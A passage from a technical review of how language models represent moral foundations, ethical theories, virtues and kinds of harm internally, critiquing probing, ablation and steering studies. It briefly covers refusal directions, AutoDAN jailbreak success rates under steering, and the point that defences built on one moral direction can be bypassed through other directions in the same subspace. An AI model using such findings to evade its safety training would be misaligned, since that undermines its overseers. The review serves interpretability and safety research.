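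The most consistent pattern he reports is that care and sanctity fell into the same cluster in 10 of 16 layers. He explains this by saying that both are about protection, of people for care and of sacred things for sanctity. His tables give reason to doubt this explanation. In the first, middle and last layers, the only three for which he gives every cosine, care and sanctity are less similar than the average pair. They may cluster together because both are far from everything else.

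*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* supports this reading. It found a middle group of fairness, loyalty and authority, with care and sanctity each on its own. Loyalty and authority were close together in all 14 models, fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12, and sanctity stood apart in 12. In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, loyalty and authority were 0.07 apart, while sanctity and authority were 0.82 apart.

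The last layer of OLMo-2 1B shows nearly the same arrangement. Pairs among fairness, liberty, loyalty and authority have an average cosine of 0.33, while pairs that involve care or sanctity average 0.21. We chose this grouping after seeing the data, so it isn't a test, but the two studies used different models, texts and measures. The arrangement also counts against the pluralist reading, since a model that barely separates loyalty from authority doesn't have five irreducible dimensions. The researchers suggest that training on human text and tuning for compliance may both make the three more similar.

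### Steering one foundation at a time

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* also tested whether the foundation vectors affect the models' answers. The researchers added each vector at strengths of up to 20% of the activation's typical length, then scored the models on a standard moral questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score for that foundation rose and fell almost in proportion to the strength. Across the 11 models tested for general knowledge, accuracy fell by no more than 2.25 percentage points. Steering with the ten sparse features had a stronger effect than steering with the full vector in 17 of 20 cases.

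These tests don't examine whether the foundations share a general moral direction. Pushing along such a direction would raise all five foundations' scores, but the researchers report only each vector's effect on its own foundation's score. Almost any small push produces a roughly proportional response, and for each foundation the researchers chose the layer with the steepest positive response. Without random vectors put through the same selection, we can't tell how unusual a result of 68 out of 70 is.

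They also steered along the care direction minus the authority direction and checked whether the models' answers about Schwartz's values moved as moral psychology predicts. The answers moved in the predicted direction in 76% of 84 cases, but the cases aren't independent, because two of the six outcomes are broad groups that contain the other four. Political self-description moved as predicted in only 4 of 14 models. Subtracting authority from care also removes whatever the two have in common, so this test can't show whether they share a parent concept either.

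Reblitz-Richardson made similar checks on OLMo-2 7B. Ablating a foundation's direction damaged continuations about that foundation more than those about the others, and the gap grew from 0.12 at layer 4 to 0.32 at layer 14 on his scale. Adding the direction had the opposite effect, with a gap of 0.08 at the lowest strength and 3.59 at the highest, where the activations were far outside their normal range. He calls these checks preliminary because he didn't compare them with random directions. They suggest that the specific parts have some effect on the model's output. But he scored each edit by the difference between the target foundation and the rest, so an equal effect on all six would cancel out.

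### Is the shared part moral or emotional?

The main gap in Reblitz-Richardson's evidence, which he acknowledges, is that the six moral directions may share an axis for emotional charge, since moral sentences tend to be upsetting or stirring and their neutral counterparts are not. His non-moral set included sentiment, but none of the other five concepts was emotional, so sentiment's near-zero cosines with them don't rule out an emotional axis common to all the moral probes.

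Models represent emotional tone, and it affects their moral judgments. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) found by intervening on models that negative outcomes depend most on the early layers and positive ones on the middle and later layers. The signal changed sign with the tone even when the topic stayed the same. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) rewrote moral scenarios so that the narrator expressed a positive or negative emotion unrelated to the act. Across seven models, positive emotion made the models judge the act more acceptable and negative emotion less so, and the added emotion reversed up to 20% of yes-or-no judgments. The more capable models were less affected. A probe trained on moral sentences could easily pick up part of this emotional signal.

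*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* checked the tone of its vignettes with a tool that scores wording from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). Average scores ranged from −0.19 for authority to +0.21 for loyalty, with social norms at 0.01. The moral vignettes were not uniformly more negative than the social-norm ones, so any shared moral direction is unlikely to simply track negative words. But the tool gave care a nearly neutral −0.07, although its vignettes include people mocking strangers, so it probably misses much of what makes such scenes upsetting.

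Reblitz-Richardson proposes a control that trains probes on emotional sentences with no moral content, such as ones about a bereavement, a ruined holiday or a long-awaited reunion, each with a neutral counterpart. If the resulting directions overlapped with the moral ones about as much as the moral ones overlap with one another, the quarter that the moral directions share would be mostly emotional, and editing it would also change how the model handles sad news that involves no wrongdoing.

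Small samples limit the precision of the other results. The dilemma probes had only about 32 training sentences each, half as many as the foundation probes. One model wrote all the sentences, so the six foundations could also share its habits of phrasing. Reblitz-Richardson found that the cosines rise when the neutral sentences contain a trace of moral content, so the exact shared fraction depends on how neutral those sentences are. All three of his models come from one developer and learned from similar text.

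## Do virtues and ethical theories share a general moral direction?

The moral foundations divide morality by subject, such as care or loyalty. An ethical theory explains what makes an act right, so two theories can agree about an act but disagree about the reason. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, give the example of deceiving a friend. A Kantian refuses because deception treats the friend merely as a means, and a utilitarian refuses because the lie would reduce overall welfare. They disagree when a lie would save a life. If a model has a general moral direction, it should appear in what the two refusals have in common. Experiments from 2026 found that directions for ethical theories have a large part in common, but much of that part may not be moral. No one appears to have tested whether honesty, courage and other individual virtues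 share a parent concept.

### Training on one theory and testing on another

In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) trained probes on the five parts of ETHICS, a benchmark of short labelled scenarios. The parts cover deontology (rules), utilitarianism (consequences), virtue (character), justice (fairness) and commonsense morality (intuition). The six models ranged from Gemma-3-4B (4 billion parameters) to Qwen-2.5-72B (72 billion).

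In a transfer test, researchers train a probe on one set of texts and test it on another without retraining. If a model used one direction for "acceptable" under every theory, a probe trained on deontology should sort justice scenarios about as well as it sorts deontology scenarios. If each theory had an unrelated direction, the probe would do no better than chance (50%) on justice scenarios. Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan tried all 25 combinations of training and test sets at 65% of each model's depth, where the probes transferred best.

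In Llama-3.3-70B, probes tested on the theory they were trained on reached 95% accuracy for virtue and 84% for utilitarianism. Accuracy was lower and uneven when probes were tested on other theories. The deontology probe reached 67% on virtue scenarios, and the commonsense probe only 51% on justice. In Mistral-7B, probes for the other theories were near chance on virtue, although the virtue probe transferred moderately well to the other theories. Virtue was isolated in almost the same way in Qwen's models with 7 and 72 billion parameters, so the pattern seems to depend more on how a developer trains its models than on their size.

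A single good/bad dimension can produce this asymmetry, although Xu and colleagues argue otherwise. A probe has a cut-off as well as a direction, and the cut-off can fail to transfer even when the direction is shared. Suppose that every theory uses the same axis of approval. Deontology scenarios lie at −1 if wrong and 1 if permissible, so a probe trained on them puts its cut-off at 0. Commonsense scenarios lie at −1 if wrong and 5 if permissible, so their probe puts its cut-off at 2. The deontology probe then classifies every commonsense scenario correctly, but the commonsense probe classifies every deontology scenario as wrong and gets half of them right, which is no better than chance.

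A misplaced cut-off could also explain why the probes stayed confident when they failed, with gaps of more than 0.4 between confidence and accuracy. Counting how often a just scenario scores higher than an unjust one would be a better measure, because it doesn't depend on the cut-off.

### What the probes learned from the benchmark

The five parts of ETHICS also ask different questions, and Xu and colleagues gave each its own prompt template.

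| Part | Question in the prompt | What the label records |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | Should this scenario occur? | whether it is permissible |
| Utilitarianism | Which is preferable? | whether the more pleasant scenario is A or B |
| Virtue | Does this behavior reflect this trait? | whether the trait fits |
| Justice | Is this scenario just? | whether it is just |
| Commonsense | Is this morally acceptable? | whether it is acceptable |

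Only three of the five labels record approval. The virtue label records whether a trait fits the behaviour described, so "yes" would be the right answer for a man who abandons his friends and the trait "cowardly". In the utilitarian part, the researchers randomised the order of the two scenarios, so the label records the position of the preferred one. Transfer to or from these two parts could therefore fail even if a model had a perfect general moral direction. The failure to transfer from commonsense to justice is more informative because both labels record approval, but a shifted cut-off could also produce it.

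The successful transfers may also have a non-moral explanation. Every prompt ended with a choice between A and B, so a probe may have learned which letter the model was about to give. When Xu and colleagues steered along the probe directions, the models' preference for A or B changed, but their ethical accuracy didn't improve. They also reworded the test scenarios without changing the meaning, and the probes' predictions for the two versions correlated only weakly. They conclude that the probes partly follow the wording of the benchmark's templates, and they qualify their earlier claims accordingly.

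Xu and colleagues also ran the deontology and utilitarianism probes on the same scenarios and scored how strongly the probes disagreed. In Llama-3.3-70B, nearly half the scenarios scored zero, which the researchers take as a possible sign that the two theories partly merge into "acceptable" and "unacceptable". But the score is the disagreement multiplied by the lower of the two probes' confidences, so it is also zero when either probe is undecided. When they retrained the probes on resampled data, the sets of low-scoring scenarios overlapped by only about 0.29, where 1 means identical sets.

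Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, found the same dependence on wording with a more controlled design. She paired each scenario with two questions, one that quoted a social rule and one that asked about outcomes. A probe told the two kinds of question apart perfectly on benchmark items. On 32 newly written items it got 19 right, within the range of chance, while a simple search for telltale keywords got 24. Shi avoids the names "deontological" and "utilitarian" because a model can distinguish two ways of asking a question without having adopted a moral theory.

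### The endorsement subspace

*How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, tested what the directions do as well as where they point, using six moral systems and 13 open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. It reports that the moral signal the models use lies in a shared "endorsement" subspace, a region of activation space spanned by a few directions. Each moral system has its own direction in this subspace, but intervening with one system's direction can replace intervening with another's. The substitution works better for some target systems than for others.

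Xu and Sun cite a workshop paper from the same conference by Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan, titled *Ethical Frameworks in LLMs Route Through a Shared Endorsement Subspace*. They describe the same result for six moral systems, but in 11 models. The two papers are very probably versions of one study, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmations.

Two directions can differ and still have the same effect on a model's answer, because a probe can use any difference between the vectors, while the answer may depend on only part of them. In an invented two-dimensional example, the deontology vector is (3, 1) and the utilitarianism vector is (3, −1), so their cosine is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. A probe can always tell them apart using the second coordinate. But if the later layers set the verdict from the first coordinate alone, adding either vector raises approval by the same amount.

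A small change to the example produces the asymmetry. Suppose that utilitarian-style answers also depend on the second number, with a weight of −0.5. The utilitarian vector then moves those answers by 3 + 0.5 = 3.5, but the deontology vector moves them by only 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. Deontological-style answers still depend on the first number alone, so either vector moves them by 3. The utilitarian vector can therefore fully replace the deontology vector, which can only partly replace the utilitarian one.

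In Shi's experiment, a direction that carried almost no information about the verdict still changed it. Her direction for the kind of question had a correlation of at most 0.025 with whether the correct verdict was permissive or prohibitive. When she added it to the activations of Qwen2.5-7B, the log-odds of "acceptable" against "unacceptable" moved by an average of 1.7, compared with 0.6 and 0.8 for two random vectors. Shi describes her two directions, one for the kind of question and one for the verdict, as orthogonal, but her evidence shows only that their readings on the texts are uncorrelated. She balanced the two factors in the data, so any two probes that each track one factor well would give uncorrelated readings, whatever the angle between them.

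### What this implies for nesting

As with the moral foundations, finding distinct directions doesn't show whether they share a parent. Interchangeability is better evidence of a shared parent, because it suggests that the directions have a common part that affects the output. It also suggests that the parts specific to each theory have little effect on the verdict. In the invented example, ablating the first axis would leave (0, 1) and (0, −1). A probe could still separate the two theories perfectly, but neither remainder would affect approval.

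In the theory of Park and colleagues, a parent is one vector, and adding it moves every child equally. The endorsement subspace fits this theory less well, because the workshop study finds that it has several dimensions and that its effects vary with the target. According to the study, a defence built around a single moral direction misses attacks that use directions at right angles to it in the same subspace. An editor who removed a single averaged "ethics" direction would face the same problem.

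It's also uncertain whether the shared part is a parent. According to Xu and Sun, the workshop study built its directions from contrasts between frameworks. Such contrasts would cancel a common parent, just as subtracting authority from care does. If the resulting directions still have a common effect on endorsement, they must share something that differs between frameworks, such as how readily each one approves of an act.

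The study also reports that researchers can recover the subspace from base models, before they are tuned as assistants. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, reshapes the subspace, but later training on people's preferences between answers does not. This fits the finding that the moral foundations emerge from ordinary next-word training, and it suggests that the choice of example answers affects the arrangement of moral concepts more than preference training does.

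### Is the common part moral?

Xu and Sun measured the common part directly in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using a different kind of vector. They recorded the activation at the end of a prompt under a neutral instruction and under an instruction to apply a defined ethical theory, then averaged the differences. If K is the Kantian vector and U the utilitarian one, each splits exactly into a shared part s and a specific part d:

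s = (K + U)/2 and d = (K − U)/2, so K = s + d and U = s − d.

For two vectors of equal length with cosine c, the specific part accounts for (1 − c)/2 of each vector's squared length, or 50% if the vectors are unrelated. Xu and Sun found 5% to 8%, which corresponds to cosines between 0.84 and 0.90, far above the 0.26 that Reblitz-Richardson found between moral foundations. Steering with either vector also had nearly the same effect on the models' answers.

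These cosines overstate how similar the two theories are, because both vectors start from the same neutral instruction. That shared starting point doesn't fully explain the similarity, though, since Xu and Sun built vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone in the same way, and those were much less similar. They also added Aristotelian virtue ethics and two theories that base morality on agreement, and found a cosine of at least 0.6 between every pair of the five.

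The shared part pointed in much the same direction as the effect of an instruction to apply an unnamed ethical framework. It was less similar to the effect of adding a non-moral paragraph of the same length, so prompt length alone doesn't explain it. But its cosine with the part shared by an economic and a legal perspective was about 0.7, so about half of its squared length lies along a direction that isn't specific to ethics. Its cosine with the part shared by the two tones was only 0.2 to 0.4. Xu and Sun interpret the shared part as a request to apply some framework. In a hierarchy, the parent of "Kantian" and "utilitarian" would then be something like "reason from a stated perspective", with law and economics as further children.

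This reading doesn't contradict the workshop study, because a vector built from instructions may capture what the model has been asked to do, while an endorsement direction captures approval of an act. But it shows that moral vectors can have a large part in common for non-moral reasons. Removing the shared part of Xu and Sun's vectors might leave a model less able to argue from any assigned viewpoint, without changing what it approves of.

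*Where Paths Split* (2026) suggests that the theories can also be separated in the model's processing. It traces points inside the layers where the pathways for utilitarian and deontological reasoning first converge and then diverge. Blocking the branch for one theory increased reasoning in the style of the other. For finer control, the method uses directions chosen to distinguish the two theories, so that what the theories share doesn't dominate those directions. Xu and Sun note that the evaluation relied on which theory a response names, and a response can name a theory without applying it.

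### Honesty, courage and kindness

The evidence on single virtues is much thinner. Probes trained on the virtue part of ETHICS classify whether a behaviour fits a trait, with all the traits pooled together, so they can't show whether honesty and courage overlap. An instruction to apply virtue ethics produces a direction for the theory, not for any single virtue. Directions for truthfulness, such as those that Sadeghi and Becker studied, concern whether a statement is true, which is different from whether the speaker is honest, since an honest person may be mistaken.

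*Geometry of Values* (2026), an ICML paper, comes closer. It sets honesty, justice and autonomy against each other in pairs, using 12,000 two-option dilemmas, and translates them into Hindi, Arabic, Spanish and Chinese. With no policy in the prompt, GPT-5-mini consistently favoured honesty over autonomy in all five languages. Two small Llama models had a strong bias toward whichever option came first. The paper's method combines task vectors, which are differences between a model's weights before and after training on a task. But forced choices between virtues can't reveal a parent concept, because an edit to "virtue" that raised the appeal of both options equally wouldn't change the model's choice.

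Abootorabi and colleagues measured the 20 human values on Schwartz's list together, which is the nearest thing to a joint study of virtues. The list includes benevolence, which is similar to kindness, but also power and security, which few people would call virtues. The study also removed whatever all the values share, so it can't show whether there is a general "virtue" component.

A test of nesting among virtues would need texts that show each virtue, each with a matched neutral version, and a comparison group of admired traits that aren't moral, such as wit and stamina. Without that group, the part the virtues share might just be praise. The test should also include the opposite vices, because they can distinguish two possible parents, moral salience (m) and moral evaluation (e). Let h be the part specific to honesty. If the parent is m, honest acts have the vector m + h and dishonest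 acts have m − h, which average to m. If the parent is e, honest acts have e + h and dishonest acts have −e − h, which average to 0. Adding m would make a model more likely to bring up both honesty and dishonesty, while adding e would favour honesty over dishonesty.

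## Do particular kinds of harm sit beneath one harm direction?

Researchers have measured harms in much finer detail than virtues. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained probes for 55 kinds of harm, such as racial hate, employment scams and weapons, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta. In nearly every layer, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of what the 55 probes had learned. The model may have one harm direction to which the specific harms add almost nothing, but the choice of harmless examples could also have produced this figure, and a study that used the same collection of harmful prompts found more variety.

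### Fifty-five probes

The harmful prompts came from CategoricalHarmfulQA, which sorts harmful instructions into broad categories and 55 subcategories. Shah and colleagues took 10 prompts from each subcategory and 10 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of general-purpose instructions. They recorded the output of each layer's attention heads at every token and trained one probe per subcategory and layer. The probes averaged 90% accuracy on held-out data.

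That accuracy is based on very little text. The researchers don't state whether they split the data by prompt or by token. If they split it by prompt, each probe was tested on a tenth of the 20 prompts, which is only two. If they split it by token, words from the same prompt ended up in both the training and test sets, which makes the test easier.

The probes did much worse on new data. Shah and colleagues tested them on 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, and 100 school maths problems, and counted a prompt as harmful if any of the 55 probes classified it so. Average accuracy was only 0.65, although harmful requests and maths problems should be easy to tell apart. Calling every prompt safe would have scored 0.5. The probes classified the maths problems well, and most errors were harmful requests that all 55 probes missed, especially in the first and last layers. In a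 replication on Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the probes missed even more harmful requests.

The researchers also looked for the words that most strongly activated each probe, using 300 prompts from a collection of toxic and ordinary text. The top ten for weapons at layer 16 included "terrorism" and "security", but also "the", "Halifax", "Fairfield" and "spokesman". Nine of the ten are also in the top ten for data theft at layer 19. The shared words include "Halifax", which has no obvious connection to either harm, and both probes seem to respond partly to the style of news reports. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may capture patterns of usage instead of harm. In one of their examples, a probe gave "weapons" a score of 0.92 in a sentence about a chef's kitchen knives.

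### What it means for one direction to carry 95%

Effective rank counts how many directions are needed to describe a set of vectors. A procedure called singular value decomposition finds perpendicular axes for the 55 probe vectors and puts them in order, starting with the axis that carries the most of their total squared length. If σ₁² is the squared length along the leading axis, σ₂² along the next, and so on, the effective rank K at a threshold τ is the smallest m for which

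(σ₁² + … + σₘ²) / (σ₁² + … + σ₅₅²) ≥ τ.

In an invented example, the vectors for fraud, (3, 2, 0), and violence, (3, 0, 2), share a harm component of 3. Their squared lengths add up to 26. The axis midway between them accounts for 22 of that total, or 85%, so the effective rank is 1 if the threshold is 80% of the total and 2 if it is 95%.

With the threshold at 0.95, Shah and colleagues found an effective rank of 1 in every layer except the second-to-last. If 55 vectors have equal length and the same cosine c between every pair, the leading axis carries (1 + 54c)/55 of their total squared length, so reaching 95% requires a cosine of about 0.95. The probes for the six moral foundations had an average cosine of only about 0.26. Shah and colleagues' calculation can detect a collapse into one direction because it doesn't subtract the average vector first, unlike the count of five dimensions for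 the foundations. The Qwen2 probes also had a low effective rank, but only at lower thresholds.

The remaining 5% shows no sign of the harm categories. Shah and colleagues clustered the probe vectors and compared the clusters with the dataset's broad categories, using a score that is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for chance. The average across layers was 0.0003, and no layer scored above 0.072. If the probes had learned a middle level of the hierarchy, such as hate or fraud, the clusters should have matched those categories.

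### Could the harmless prompts create the common direction?

Shah and colleagues call the 10 Alpaca prompts "a safe baseline", which implies that all 55 probes shared them, although they don't say so explicitly. A shared neutral set can produce a cosine of about 0.5 between unrelated concepts, as it did in the control for the moral foundations, and a much higher one under some conditions.

Suppose that the average activation for each harm category lies at a distance r from some common point, each in a direction of its own, so that the categories have nothing in common. The average for the harmless prompts lies at a distance d from the same point, in yet another direction. Each harm direction then consists of a step of length d away from the harmless prompts, which is the same for all categories, and a step of length r that is specific to the category. The cosine between any two harm directions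 is

d² / (d² + r²).

If d equals r, the cosine is 0.5. If d is 4.4 times r, it is 0.95. So a cosine of 0.95 only requires the harmless prompts to differ from the harmful ones about four times as much as the harmful categories differ from one another. That difference could come from harm, but also from wording or format, since the two groups of prompts come from different datasets.

Differences in format can be large. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) found that every harmful instruction in AdvBench, another widely used set, ends with a full stop, while most Alpaca prompts don't. The final character alone separates the two sets almost perfectly, so he removed the final punctuation before measuring anything.

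In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) showed that probes trained against Alpaca learn such patterns in models including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They kept the phrasing of harmful prompts but made the content harmless, changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread". A probe trained on AdvBench and Alpaca classified only 20.6% of these prompts as harmless, but 96.0% after they were reworded, so it had mostly learned the phrasing. Probes trained on two other harmful sets were more than 99% accurate on their own data but recognised only 7.5% and 29.0% of the HarmBench requests as harmful, which resembles the misses in Shah and colleagues' test.

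Wang and colleagues did not examine the 55 probes, so this is only a plausible explanation of the common direction. One way to test it is to compare two kinds of harm directly, without harmless prompts. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) did this for two categories of refused requests in Gemma-2-9B-IT, a chat model from Google. A classifier trained only on the two categories separated them perfectly, and ordinary prompts scored about midway between them, so the distinction did not depend on the shared baseline.

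Shah and colleagues report no such comparison, so their nearly parallel probes don't show that the model confuses weapons with scams. A probe trained to separate weapons prompts from 10 harmless prompts is given no examples of scams, so its training doesn't push it to distinguish weapons from scams. The low effective rank describes the probes, and the activations may vary along many more directions.

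### Reading the same harm in more than one way

Shah and colleagues also removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probes averaged about 87% accuracy, only 3 percentage points lower than the originals. They were also nearly parallel to one another, with one axis accounting for at least 84% of their squared length in every layer. The researchers suggest that each kind of harm may have a nonlinear representation. But the new probes were linear too, so a simpler reading is that harmful and harmless prompts differ along several directions.

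Removing a probe's direction leaves part of the difference between two groups' averages. In the earlier example of two groups whose averages differ equally along a noisy axis and a quieter one, the best separator is (0.24, 0.97). Removing this direction shrinks a difference of (1, 1) between the averages to (0.71, −0.18), about half the original distance. With thousands of dimensions, a new probe can combine many such remaining differences.

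Llorente-Saguer removed the difference between the harmful and harmless averages in four small chat models. A newly fitted classifier then ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one about 60% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. The method almost guarantees this result, because a linear classifier has little left to use once the two averages coincide. The result is therefore weak evidence for a single harm direction.

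His other results make a single direction less likely. He computed one harm direction from the highest value of each activation coordinate across the words of the prompt, and another from the activation at the last token of the formatted prompt. The two directions were 73 degrees apart (a cosine of about 0.29), although each still classified prompts well on activations extracted the other way. Either could serve as the parent in a hierarchy, and they would give different child-specific components.

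The direction for a single kind of harm also changes between layers. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) computed a self-harm direction at each layer of four models. Directions in neighbouring layers had cosines of 0.76 to 0.92, but those from the first and last thirds of the model had cosines of 0.14 to 0.38. In the Gemma model, the self-harm signal was spread over many dimensions.

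### Why removal did little and steering did a lot

Shah and colleagues tested whether the common direction affects what the model writes. They gave the model 100 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench and used Llama Guard 3, a model trained to detect harmful content, to judge the answers. They also measured the model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Change to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Safe answers | MMLU accuracy |
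|---|---|---|
| none | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| all 55 directions removed | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| dominant direction removed | 0.91 | 0.60 |

A rise from 0.89 to 0.91 is two prompts in 100, which could easily be noise. Steering along the dominant direction had a much larger effect. At the best strength, every answer was safe and accuracy on MMLU fell slightly. Against AutoDAN, which keeps rewriting a harmful prompt until the model complies, steering at the strength that worked best on JailbreakBench cut the share of successful attacks from 0.94 to 0.50. On Qwen2, AutoDAN succeeded every time with or without steering.

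Removing a direction changes an activation by at most its component along that direction, while steering can push any activation beyond its normal range, however small that component was.

The difference between removing a signal and subtracting along its direction grows when the model has the same information in several directions, as the second set of probes suggests it does. Suppose the later layers add up two harm signals, each 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one, and the model's behaviour changes if the total falls below 0.5. A harmful request has a total of 2. Removing one signal leaves 1, so the behaviour stays the same. Subtracting 2 along that signal's direction brings the total to 0, and the behaviour changes.

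The removal of all 55 directions may also have been incomplete. The researchers' formula removes one direction at a time, and they don't mention making the directions perpendicular first. Without that step, removing nearly parallel directions can leave a lot behind. For example, the activation (0, 1) lies in the plane spanned by the directions (1, 0) and (0.95, 0.31), so removing that plane should leave nothing. Removing the two directions in turn leaves (−0.30, 0.90), which is 95% as long as the original.

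Shah and colleagues make the model safer by subtracting the dominant direction, which is also puzzling. If the direction represented "this request is harmful", subtracting it should make the model treat a harmful request as harmless and answer it. Singular value decomposition finds an axis but doesn't determine which end is positive, so the subtracted vector may have pointed away from harm. Alternatively, the direction may represent harmful text in general, including text the model is about to write. Shah and colleagues did not steer with random directions of the same strength, so their result shows that a strong push can make the answers safer, but not that the push acted through a concept of harm.

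Even a well-controlled result would not show that a direction is unique. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) requires that adding a direction induces a behaviour and removing it suppresses that behaviour. A single direction can meet this standard for refusals that come from safety training, but several distinct directions meet it about equally well.

### "This is harmful" and "I should refuse"

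Part of what the harm probes have in common could be refusal, because they were trained on a chat model, which refuses many harmful requests in much the same way whatever the harm. Zhao and colleagues, whose reply-inversion test separated a model's judgment of a request from its refusal, found that the harmfulness signal is strongest at the last token of the user's instruction, while the refusal signal is strongest at the last token of the formatted prompt, after the markers that the chat format adds. When they left out these markers, Llama 3 refused 58.9% of harmful instructions instead of 96.0%.

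When the models wrongly accepted harmful requests, the activations at the end of the instruction resembled those for refused harmful requests, but the activations at the end of the formatted prompt resembled those for accepted harmless ones. In Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Adding either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests, although the harmfulness direction was much less effective than the refusal direction in Llama 2 and Qwen2.

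A multilingual model shows a similar split between layers. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026), the separation between harmful and harmless requests was weak and peaked at layer 9, while the activation change that accompanied a refusal kept growing, from a length of 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18. The cosine between the two directions was at most 0.10 at every layer. Unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space would also have cosines that small, so the differences in layer and size are better evidence of the split.

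The two signals also seem to have different origins. Llorente-Saguer found that harmful requests are about as easy to detect in base models as in their chat versions. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found that the refusal direction in the chat version of OLMo-3 7B had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with its nearest counterpart in the base model.

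He then tested what refusal depends on in OLMo-3, using 42 pairs of matched requests. He copied part of the activation from one request into the other and checked whether the model's response changed accordingly. He first copied a single harm direction, then widened the copied part to a three-dimensional moral subspace built from three datasets of moral texts. The model's moral judgments changed more as the copied part grew, but its refusals changed about as much with the harm direction alone as with the full subspace. About three-quarters of what drives refusal lay outside the moral subspace. This suggests that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on a general harm signal and not on most finer moral distinctions. The pattern did not hold in Llama 3.1, where refusals depended on broader moral content, and the sample was too small to settle the question for Qwen2.5.

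*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) argues that safety has no separate region in activation space, because harmful and useful prompts activate overlapping parts of it. A harm direction could still exist, since two groups of points can occupy the same region and still lie mostly on opposite sides of it.

### The kinds of harm under each signal

Zhao and colleagues also used CategoricalHarmfulQA, the source of the 55 subcategories, and computed separate harmfulness and refusal directions for its broad categories. In Qwen2, the refusal direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine of 0.89 with those of the other categories. The harmfulness directions differed much more, with an average of 0.6 for the same category. Even 0.6 may overstate how much the harms share, because the researchers appear to have compared every category with the same harmless instructions.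 By the formula above, this can give unrelated categories a cosine of 0.5.

Their steering test is more informative than the cosine similarities. They took harmful requests from the hate, harassment and violence category, asked Qwen2 whether each could cause harm, and subtracted a harmfulness direction to change the answer to "No".

| Harmfulness direction subtracted | Requests answered "No" |
|---|---|
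| hate, harassment and violence (the requests' own category) | 100% |
| adult content | 100% |
| average of all categories | 52% |
| political campaigning | 32% |

The results suggest that the categories partly share a harm direction, since the four rows differ but directions other than the requests' own also work to some extent. Adult content seems to be much closer to hate and violence than political campaigning is. The average direction, the natural candidate for a general harm concept, changed only about half of the answers. These figures come from one test category in one model, at the layer where each direction worked best, and Zhao and colleagues report no random direction for comparison.

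In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found that refusal directions have both a shared part and specific parts. They computed directions for 11 types of request that a model may decline, including hate speech, help with crimes, and requests that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma-2-9B, typical cosines between the directions were 0.4 to 0.6, but some of this overlap may come from the method, because most of the directions shared one pool of harmless prompts. The safety-related types formed one cluster, and the incomplete and impossible requests formed another. These clusters look like a middle level in a hierarchy, but the concept above them is "decline the request", which isn't a moral concept.

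Steering along any of the 11 directions made Gemma refuse at least 92% of both harmful and harmless prompts, but the wording of the refusals differed. For example, directions from one safety benchmark produced moral judgments or professional disclaimers, while the direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion. Joad and colleagues then broke the directions down into sparse-autoencoder features. They found a small set of features that recur across the types and a larger number that belong to only one or a few types, such as features for harassment or for helping with crimes.

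Not every dimension of safety corresponds to a kind of harm. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, measured how safety training changed the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, using the same definition of effective rank as Shah and colleagues. When they trained the model on example answers, one direction was enough to describe the change in the first 10 layers, and the number needed peaked around layer 20. The dominant direction predicted whether the model would refuse. The smaller directions responded to how a request was framed, such as fiction or role-play, rather than to whether it involved weapons or fraud.

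## Would an edit to the parent concept reach every child concept?

Suppose a model's activation is (2, 1, 0) when it reads about violence and (2, 0, 1) when it reads about fraud, and the first number represents harm in general. Adding 3 to the first number changes the activations to (5, 1, 0) and (5, 0, 1). Both move by the same amount, so the difference between them is still (0, 1, −1), and a later step that compares the two linearly gives the same result as before. Park and colleagues found the same thing on average when they tested this at the model's last step, though individual pairs of words varied a good deal.

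Ablating harm sets the first number to 0, which removes only what violence and fraud had in common and leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). A probe can still tell the two apart, and can tell either from a neutral text at (0, 0, 0). Whether the model's behavior changes depends on which numbers its later layers use. In this invented example, they compute a refusal score as a weighted sum of all three.

| Weights in the refusal score | Violence, before and after ablating harm | Fraud, before and after ablating harm |
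|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 2 → 0 | 2 → 0 |
| (0.5, 1, 1) | 2 → 1 | 2 → 1 |
| (0, 2, 2) | 2 → 2 | 2 → 2 |
| (1, 2, 0) | 4 → 2 | 2 → 0 |

The models in the top three rows behave identically before the edit and have the same angles between their concept vectors. Yet the same edit eliminates refusals in one, halves the score in another and does nothing in the third. In the bottom row, it eliminates the score for fraud and halves the score for violence, the uneven pattern that Park, Jeong and colleagues' remainders suggested. An edit to the parent changes a child's behaviour only to the extent that later computation uses the shared part, so the geometry alone doesn't determine the edit's effect.

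Zhao and colleagues found that their harmfulness direction triggered refusals less reliably than their refusal direction. They speculate that the model bases refusal on the harmfulness signal, but that this signal alone is sometimes not enough.

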